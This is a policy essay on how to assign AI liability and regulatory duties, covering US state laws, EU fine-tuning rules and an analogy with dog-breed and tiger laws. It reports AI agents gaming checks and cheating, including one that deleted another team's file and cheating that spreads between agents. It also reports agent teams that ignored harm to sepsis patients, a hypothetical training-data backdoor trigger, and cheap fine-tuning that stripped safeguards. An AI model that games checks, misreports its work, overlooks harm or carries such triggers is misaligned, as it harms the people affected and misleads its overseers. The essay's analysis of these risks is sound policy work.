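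A developer that causes harm may also escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know which model a criminal used or be able to prove the developer was careless, and the damage may be spread so widely that no one has much reason to sue. If a claim in the example had only a 50% chance of success, the developer's expected liability would fall to $100 million. Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI investigated and disclosed its role. A less open company might have kept quiet, which is a strong reason to require incident reports even if lawmakers otherwise prefer to rely on liability.

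The best argument for liability is often its low administrative cost, because courts act only when someone is harmed, while regulation costs regulators and companies money every year. But there are so few frontier developers that supervising them need not be expensive. Supervising ten companies at $30 million each would cost $300 million a year, which would be worth paying if it reduced the yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. Supervising 10,000 small developers at $1 million each would cost $10 billion a year, and would have to prevent far more harm to be worthwhile.

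The case for setting rules for frontier developers in advance is strongest for rare and enormous harms, and liability can deal with many of the smaller ones. Shavell thought a combination usually works best. Regulators know too little to set every precaution correctly, so a company that has met the minimum standard should still face a lawsuit if it ignored an obvious danger. ARI's proposal likewise would not give developers immunity for following the federal rules.

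## When should the duty fall on the deployer?

A deployer should bear the duty when the harm depends on choices it controls, such as what it uses a model for, which data it supplies and who checks the results. The developer should bear it when the harm begins in training, where deployers cannot see it. Many harms depend on both the training and the deployer's choices. Legislators in Texas and Colorado also struggled to write duties for deployers that did not burden many harmless uses.

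### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawmakers can use this principle to decide who should bear liability or a regulatory duty, and Shavell's criteria to choose between the two.

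Suppose a retailer uses Heron, a model from the imaginary developer Pellworth, to rank job applicants. The retailer tells Heron to favour people who resemble its current managers, most of whom are men, and qualified women lose $200,000 a year in wages as a result. The duty should fall on the retailer because it chose the instruction and the data, and it can check and correct the rankings for $20,000. Pellworth would first have to audit the retailer, at a cost of $80,000.

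Suppose someone planted text on websites that Pellworth used as training data, and Heron learned from it to rank any application containing one odd phrase first. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of attacks like this, in which a model works normally until a trigger appears in its input. The retailer can't search the training data, so it would have to guess the phrase. If 2,000 employers each spent $10,000 looking for the defect, they would spend $20 million in total and probably find nothing. Pellworth could search its data once for $3 million, and a single repair would protect every customer.

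In practice, it is often less clear who should bear the duty. An employer with 30 applicants a year can't distinguish bias from chance, but a developer that pools results from thousands of employers might be able to. Even a large employer needs to know what the developer tested and where the model tends to fail. A sensible law may therefore require the deployer to check its own use and the developer to supply the information needed for that check.

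### The case for rules on use

Much of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and an employer may not reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions, states explicitly that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim.

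The setting also determines much of the risk. A model that invents a fact in a pub quiz does no damage, but the same mistake in a patient's notes could kill someone. The deployer knows the setting, which the developer can't always foresee. Rules on use also let a start-up train a new kind of model without permission, since duties begin only when someone puts it to a regulated use, such as deciding who gets a loan.

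*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, goes further and argues that there should be no AI regulation as such. It says the law should punish bad outcomes whatever the means, as it bans killing with a hammer or a car, because technologies change quickly while the interests that law protects do not. The article also mocks the definition of AI in Colorado's 2024 law, which it says might cover a light switch. The complaint has some merit. Colorado's 2026 law no longer defines AI, but its definition of automated decision-making technology is so broad that legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls by name.

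Technology-neutral law works best when victims know what happened to them. A rejected applicant may not know that a program scored the application, let alone the reason for the score, so they may never complain. A duty to tell people about automated decisions makes the existing ban on discrimination easier to enforce. The duty does little about hidden defects, because a deployer can't disclose a defect it doesn't know about.

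### The same model, alone and in a team

A deployer's choices can change how safely a model works even when the model stays the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message one another.

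One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents learned from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished programs on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

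No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending, and teams missed more cases. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
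|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients on average. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer that tested Mythos Preview on its own, or in a team on the news task, would not have predicted the sepsis result.

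The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and their agents were more likely to ignore harm they noticed, explain it away or pass it on. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. This gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't control those behaviours directly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

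Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one programmer agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points. Combining the two raised it by 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

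A program that treated everyone would catch every case, but at a cost of $4,000 per patient, so a higher score is not always better. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise as the standard. They also tested only models from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, on tasks that forced a conflict between safety and business goals.

Even so, the study is good evidence that regulators cannot judge a system's safety from its model alone. The company that assembles a team of agents can easily name a safety lead, so it should have a duty to do so. That company will usually be the deployer. If a developer sells the team ready-made, the duty should fall on the developer, because it chose the arrangement.

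### Texas and the job advertisement

The main difficulty with use-based rules is deciding which uses to cover. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect people's access to services or opportunities, such as loans, insurance or jobs. At least a dozen other states have considered bills with the same basic framework.

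HB 1709 defined a decision so broadly that it included small choices leading to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply, so the business might have had to assess its use of the platform. It might also have had to assess its use of a chatbot to help write the job description. They describe a small business, but the bill exempted many small firms, so a large retailer is a better example. If the retailer had 100 such uses and each assessment took 20 hours, it would spend 2,000 hours a year on assessments, about one full-time job.

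The advertisement can still be harmful, however. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues reported that Facebook had shown some of their test advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, and some for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85% female, although the researchers had targeted the same people with both. The bill's main mistake was to make the employer assess an algorithm it could neither inspect nor change, rather than to cover job advertisements. Facebook could avoid that harm much more cheaply than the employer could.

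Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that this paperwork would discourage companies from adopting AI and move decisions about it from ordinary staff to senior managers, who are less likely to discover new uses. An impact assessment would also not help users detect that training had produced a model that deceives or blackmails them.

Texas passed a narrower law, HB 149, later in 2025. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. This removes most of the paperwork, but an employer that carelessly uses a biased ranking tool does not violate the ban.

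### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to prevent careless discrimination as well. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations". According to DLA Piper (2024), he objected that it regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" instead of banning discriminatory conduct, and that compliance was complex. He asked legislators to revisit the law before it took effect.

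Colorado legislators failed to agree on changes to the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they came close to a deal that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reports that technology companies objected because developers would have had to pay for harm to people they never dealt with. Representative Brianna Titone told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the companies "do not want any liability". Legislators settled for delaying the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025).

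In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis unanimously agreed on a replacement for the 2024 law. Meanwhile xAI sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered xAI's request. Legislators passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, before the 2024 law had taken effect.

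| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Information for deployers about a system's uses and limits | Developers | Kept |
| Notice to people before an automated decision | Deployers | Kept |
| Human review after an unfavourable decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

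Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal to complaints about complexity, pressure from industry and xAI's lawsuit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds wider fears of overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. None of these reasons shows that the original duties would have failed to reduce discrimination, which nobody can know because no company ever had to comply with them.

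The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, avoids the problem with the Texas bill by excluding advertising. It also divides liability by fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the retailer 70% responsible and Pellworth 30%. Pellworth then owes $30,000. Under joint liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from Pellworth if the retailer went bankrupt. Dividing liability by fault is fairer to a developer that could not have prevented the retailer's mistake, but the applicant bears the loss if either company can't pay.

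A developer is liable under these provisions only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. Pellworth could therefore forbid customers to use Heron for hiring, and a retailer that ignored the ban would be responsible for the results. That is reasonable if the retailer caused the bias, but less so if a hidden defect in Heron did. When Pellworth does sell Heron for hiring, it can't use its contract to make the retailer pay for Pellworth's own part in any discrimination, because the law voids such clauses.

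Without the duty of care, the law no longer requires the retailer to look for bias. The retailer still has a reason to look if it expects rejected applicants to sue under older discrimination laws, and the required notices make such lawsuits more likely. Enforcement of the notices may be light at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that this plan is not binding, so businesses can't rely on it.

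### When does a company that modifies a model become its developer?

Many companies fall between developer and deployer because they fine-tune another company's model, which means training it further, usually on examples of one kind of task. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes the developer of the modified model if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

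Training Heron took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP to meet the test, which would cost roughly $51 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. If Heron has a trillion parameters, training it on 100 million tokens of new examples takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/60,000 of the amount required.

Small changes can still make a model much more dangerous. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests they tried. The compute test was meant to exempt companies that make minor adjustments, but it also exempts anyone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards.

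If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. A start-up that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Heron would therefore count as a developer if it did not know Heron's total, but not if it did. Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If three of them each added 30% of the original compute, arguably none would become a developer, although the final model would have received almost twice the original compute.

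Colorado's test depends on purpose instead. A company becomes a developer if it deliberately changes a system's intended use so that the system influences decisions about jobs, loans or other matters the law covers. A start-up that fine-tunes Heron to screen tenants would become a developer however little compute it used, and Pellworth would not be responsible for that new use. The EU has a similar rule for companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. Under Colorado's draft rules of August 2026, a company that builds one covered system into another would also have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog.

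Placing the duty on the deployer when the intended use changes suits harms that arise from a new use, because the company that chose the use can best test for them. But if a start-up trains Heron to stop refusing requests for help with hacking, and still offers it as a general assistant, the intended use has not changed. A better test for that case would be whether the modification weakened a safeguard or added a dangerous ability. If Pellworth had to share its safety tests, the start-up could check this by repeating them on the modified model, which would cost far less than designing new ones.

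## How far does the comparison between dogs and AI models hold?

A dog's breed and a model's training compute are both better guides to how much harm is possible than to how likely it is. The comparison holds less well for the scale of harm, because a dog can injure only a few people, while a developer can run a million copies of one model. For the most capable models, laws on dangerous wild animals such as tigers may be a better precedent than laws on dog breeds.

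### Identifying the breed

An official who enforces a breed ban usually has to judge a dog by its appearance. In *Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff* (2015), Olson, Levy and colleagues compared the judgements of staff at four animal shelters with DNA tests on 120 dogs. The staff collectively labelled 52% of the dogs as pit bull types, while the tests identified 21%. The least accurate person wrongly labelled almost half of the dogs that were not pit bull types. Members of the public also judge breed poorly. In *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), Morrill, Hekman and colleagues asked 26,639 volunteers to guess the breeds behind 30 mixed-breed dogs, and the volunteers identified on average about a fifth of each dog's ancestry.

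Staff at a San Diego shelter did much better. *A canine identity crisis* (Gunter, Barber and Wynne, 2018) found that the staff recognised 87 of the 114 dogs with at least a quarter pit bull ancestry and mislabelled only four of the 270 with none. Most of the dogs they missed were only a quarter pit bull. The National Canine Research Council, which opposes breed bans, objects that the study grouped four breeds together as pit bull types, which made a match easier. This is a fair criticism if the study is used to judge how well staff can name breeds, but officials enforcing a ban on all four would not need to tell them apart.

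Even San Diego's low error rate could cause trouble in a town where pit bulls are less common than in a shelter. Suppose 600 of a town's 10,000 dogs have substantial pit bull ancestry. With the same error rates, officials would correctly label about 458 of them as pit bulls and wrongly label about 139 of the other 9,400. Nearly a quarter of the dogs labelled as pit bulls would have no pit bull ancestry.

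DNA tests do not always settle a dog's breed. Taiwan bans the American Pit Bull Terrier and the American Staffordshire Terrier but not the American Bully, a newer breed descended largely from them. In *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent samples from 21 dogs to two testing companies. Both companies returned results for 16 of the dogs, and they agreed on the main breed of eight of them.

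Three of the eight disagreements were between the two banned breeds, so they would not have affected whether an owner could keep the dog. Another three would have, because one company identified the dogs as mainly American Bully, which is legal, and the other as mainly American Staffordshire Terrier, which is banned. The second company had no American Bully in its database, so it assigned the dogs to the breeds they most resembled.

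Training compute is easier to establish than a dog's breed if the regulator can see the developer's records. Disputes are mostly about which computing to count. People without those records are much like the volunteers who guessed the breeds of mixed-breed dogs, because they cannot tell from a model's answers how much compute its training took.

### Does the category predict behaviour?

According to *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between "dangerous dogs" and other domestic dog breeds* (Hammond, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), breed bans are based on the assumptions that dogs largely inherit aggression and that aggression varies little within a breed.

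Morrill and colleagues tested both kinds of assumption for behaviour in general, using owner surveys covering 18,385 dogs and DNA from 2,155. Genes explained more than 25% of the variation in most behavioural traits, but breed explained only 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. Breed was almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked. American Pit Bull Terriers were 1.4 times as likely as a random dog to score in the top quarter for friendliness to people.

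These results weaken the case for judging a dog's temperament by its breed, but they do not rule out large differences in rare, extreme behaviour. Suppose a dog is dangerous only if its aggression is at least three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average for ordinary dogs. About 1.35 in 1,000 ordinary dogs would be dangerous, compared with 6.2 in 1,000, more than four times as many, in a breed whose average is half a standard deviation higher. Even if half of all dogs belonged to that breed, breed would explain only about 6% of the variation in aggression.

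The surveys also relied on owners, who may see what they expect of a breed, and they did not measure how badly a dog could hurt someone. In Morrill and colleagues' data, the effect of breed was about five times as large on physical traits, such as size and coat, as on behaviour. A ban on powerful breeds is therefore easier to justify by the injuries these dogs can inflict than by how often they attack.

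Some of the apparent effect of breed may come from owners. The American Veterinary Medical Association's review *Dog bite risk and prevention* notes that owners of stigmatised breeds are more likely to have been involved in crime or violence, so the owners' behaviour may explain why some breeds bite more. If so, a ban that moved these owners to other breeds would prevent few bites.

### Variation among AI models

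AI models also differ greatly in how they behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy an automatic check without doing the task properly. It puts AI agents through 25 scenarios, five times for each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

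The table gives some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's report on it.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
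| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, but the two differ in generation and size, so comparing them is not a clean test of how differently models from the same company can behave. Neon and Hydrogen are a closer match, since both belong to the Gemini 4 family and came out in November 2026, and Hydrogen still cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Some of that gap could be chance, because the measured rates are uncertain. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

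Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of this variation compute explains. Morrill and colleagues were able to make that calculation for dog breeds. The developer seems to matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. However, Google's models varied widely in how much they cheated, which suggests that knowing the developer is not enough to predict a model's behavior either.

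The dog comparison fails in one way that favours rules on individual models. Two pit bulls have different genes and upbringings, so a test of one reveals little about the other. Copies of a model have identical weights, so testers who learn how one copy behaves in a given setting can expect the others to behave much the same way there. A regulator could therefore restrict a named model on better evidence than a town has for restricting a breed.

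However, the setting can change the result greatly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a company's team of agents will behave.

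A model's behavior also depends on its instructions, much as a dog's depends on training and supervision. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. A strict warning reduced cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning. Some of those increases may be due to chance, since each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, but the overall fall is too large to be explained that way.

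### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A cheating rate measures a tendency. A test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network measures an ability. The expected harm from a model acting on its own depends on both:

number of tasks × share in which it misbehaves × average harm each time

If a weak model misbehaves in half of its tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, its expected damage is $500 per task. If a much more capable model misbehaves in only 1% of its tasks but does $1 million of damage each time, its expected damage is $10,000 per task, 20 times as much. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning from the UK AI Security Institute that harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

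If a criminal is directing a model, its ability and the strength of its safeguards matter much more than its tendency to cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests safeguards separately, and found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal adds that Google's newest models, which did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in material they read. A model can therefore be safe in one respect and unsafe in another, so a single category of "well-behaved" models would be as crude as a list of friendly dog breeds.

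Training compute is at best a proxy for what a model can do, and a worse one for how it behaves, just as a dog's breed is a better proxy for its strength than for its temper. A compute threshold cannot distinguish a model that cheats in 1% of its tasks from one that cheats in half. It is easier to defend as a way to find models that could do great damage if they misbehaved or if malicious people gained access to them.

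### When the category changes

The XL Bully shows how a list can go out of date without anyone trying to evade it. The list under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 originally consisted of the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. Over the following years, American breeders developed the American Bully, mainly from pit bull terriers and American Staffordshire Terriers, and bred some dogs to be larger. The United Kennel Club, an American registry, recognised the breed in 2013, and the XL variety reached the UK at about the same time. Most of these dogs did not match the description of a pit bull terrier that British police used, so people could own them legally.

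The American breeders who developed the XL Bully had no reason to design a dog around British law. Some British buyers may have chosen one because pit bulls were illegal, but no study has established how many did. The spread of XL Bullies is therefore good evidence that a fixed list misses new dangers, but only weak evidence that people deliberately substituted them for banned dogs.

The UK's 2023 definition of an XL Bully sets a minimum shoulder height of 20 inches (51 cm) for adult males and 19 inches (48 cm) for adult females. Yang and colleagues report that the United Kennel Club's standard for the American Bully gives a range of 17 to 20 inches for males and 16 to 19 for females. Most dogs within that standard are too short to be banned, and breeders could keep selecting for weight and strength without adding height.

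No developer is publicly known to have built a model to stay under a legal compute threshold. Anthropic trained several capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but better training methods are enough to explain that. The clearest documented case of an AI product designed around a threshold involves chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut from 600 to 400. A year later the government removed that rate from the rule.

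A list of AI models or a fixed technical threshold needs revising much more often than a list of dog breeds. Breeders needed many generations of dogs to produce the XL Bully, and Parliament took 32 years to add the type to its list. AI developers release new models every few months, and chip designers got round the American rule within weeks.

### The number needed to ban

Doctors sometimes measure a treatment by how many patients they must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Patronek, Slater and Marder (2010), in *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation*, applied the idea to banning dog breeds, using bite records and estimates of each breed's population. According to Faunalytics' summary, they found that a community would have to remove about 100,000 dogs of a breed to prevent one serious bite.

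The blog post *Number needed to ban* (2010) praised the measure but predicted that supporters of bans would object that it depends on unreliable bite reports. The objection has some merit, because if records include only half of the serious bites, the true number is 50,000. That is still very large, and it would be larger if some owners replaced their banned dogs with others that bite.

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much harm each bite does, as well as on how many dogs must be removed to prevent one. Suppose a serious bite does $100,000 of damage, including the victim's suffering, and that removing 100,000 dogs prevents one such bite a year. The benefit is then $1 a year for each dog removed, and hardly any owner would give up a pet for that. If the prevented attack would have been fatal and a death is valued at $10 million, the benefit rises to $100 a year per dog, which is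 still much less than most owners spend on dog food.

Now suppose the harm is a million times larger, so that each AI model in a group has the same 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The number needed to ban is still 100,000, but the benefit of removing one model is now $1 million a year. A safety report that cost $200,000 would be worth requiring if it removed at least a fifth of the risk. Withdrawing a model worth $100 million a year to the public would be worthwhile only if its annual chance of disaster were above 1 in 1,000.

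Nobody knows how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster. Towns can estimate how often dogs bite because there are millions of dogs and thousands of bites. If 30 frontier models each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster each year, the first disaster would take about 3,300 years on average. After a century without one, regulators could hardly distinguish that risk from one ten times smaller. They therefore have to estimate the risk from tests, smaller incidents and arguments about how a disaster might happen, all of which leave much more room for disagreement than bite records do.

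Copying also concentrates the harm. A group of 100,000 dogs, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously biting someone in a given year, will cause about one serious bite in an average year and almost never more than five. If 100,000 copies of a model share a flaw with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a given year, the average is also one failure a year, but all the copies fail together about once in 100,000 years. An insurer can pay for the dog bites out of regular premiums but would struggle to pay for 100,000 failures at once, so compulsory insurance and liability are less adequate for AI disasters than for dog bites.

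### Tigers

Britain and the United States restrict private ownership of tigers whatever the individual animal has done, although campaigners against breed bans often argue that the law should judge an animal by its actions. In Britain, the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires a private owner to get a local council licence before keeping an animal of a listed species, however gentle it is. A vet inspects the premises, and the owner must have insurance. In the United States, the Big Cat Public Safety Act of 2022 banned people from keeping tigers, lions and similar cats as pets, except those that existing owners registered. Zoos with a federal licence may still keep them.

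Liability for animals also depends on the species. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is generally liable for any damage it does, even if the keeper took every precaution. Someone bitten by a dog normally has to prove, among other things, that the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. American courts have traditionally made a similar distinction between wild and domestic animals.

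The English Act defines a species as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. A species that rarely attacks can therefore qualify if its attacks are likely to do severe damage.

Judges have accepted that this rule is over-inclusive. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge thought the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. He still held the circus liable without proof of carelessness, because the law classified elephants by the habits of the species rather than the training of one animal.

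Category rules suit tigers much better than pit bulls. Nearly every adult tiger can kill a person, and careful keeping reduces the risk without making the animal tame. Officials can recognise a tiger at a glance. Few people want one, so a ban or a costly licence affects few people. Breeders can't easily produce a legal substitute with the same appeal. These differences don't prove that tiger laws reduce injuries.

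### Is a highly capable model more like a breed or a species?

The answer depends on how the law defines the group.

| Question | Pit bulls | Tigers | Models above a compute threshold | Models that pass a test of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can nearly all of them do severe harm? | No | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, of the kind tested |
| Do they behave alike? | No | Largely | No | Probably not |
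| Do many people benefit from them? | Yes | No | Yes | Often |
| Are they easy to identify? | Not always | Yes | Yes, from company records | Only after good tests |

Models above a compute threshold resemble a dog breed in the most important respects. Many are probably harmless, they vary widely in behaviour, and similar models fall just below the threshold. Models that can give real help with a biological weapon are closer to a species such as the tiger, because that ability makes severe harm possible however the model usually behaves. But these models may also help millions of people write software or study for exams, and tigers offer no comparable benefit. A rule copied from the tiger laws would therefore deprive the public of far more, unless it let people use the models behind strong safeguards, as zoos let visitors see tigers.

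Legal scholars have compared intelligent machines with animals for decades. In *Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), Sam Lehman-Wilzig considered the law on dangerous animals as one of several models for intelligent machines. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, in *Robots as Animals* (2009), proposed treating some robots like domesticated animals when deciding who should pay for an injury. Kate Darling argued in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better comparison for robots than people are. She points out that societies have long used animals that act on their own, without treating them as legally responsible for what they do.

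*Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) objects to the comparison, partly because people design robots. This difference matters for liability. A tiger has no maker, so the law holds its keeper responsible. An AI developer chooses how to train a model, can often change its behaviour, and may know of defects that no customer could find. A rule that treated every deployer like a pet owner would therefore place too little liability on the developer. The developer is more like the breeder of a dangerous dog, though a breeder cannot correct dogs already sold, as a developer often can with a software update.

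In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and make developers pay for resulting harm even if they took reasonable care. American courts generally apply that rule only to activities that remain highly risky despite reasonable care and are not in common use. More than a billion people use AI, so using it would fail the second condition. Training a frontier model might meet it, since only a few companies do so, but a court would still need evidence that the risk remained high despite reasonable care.
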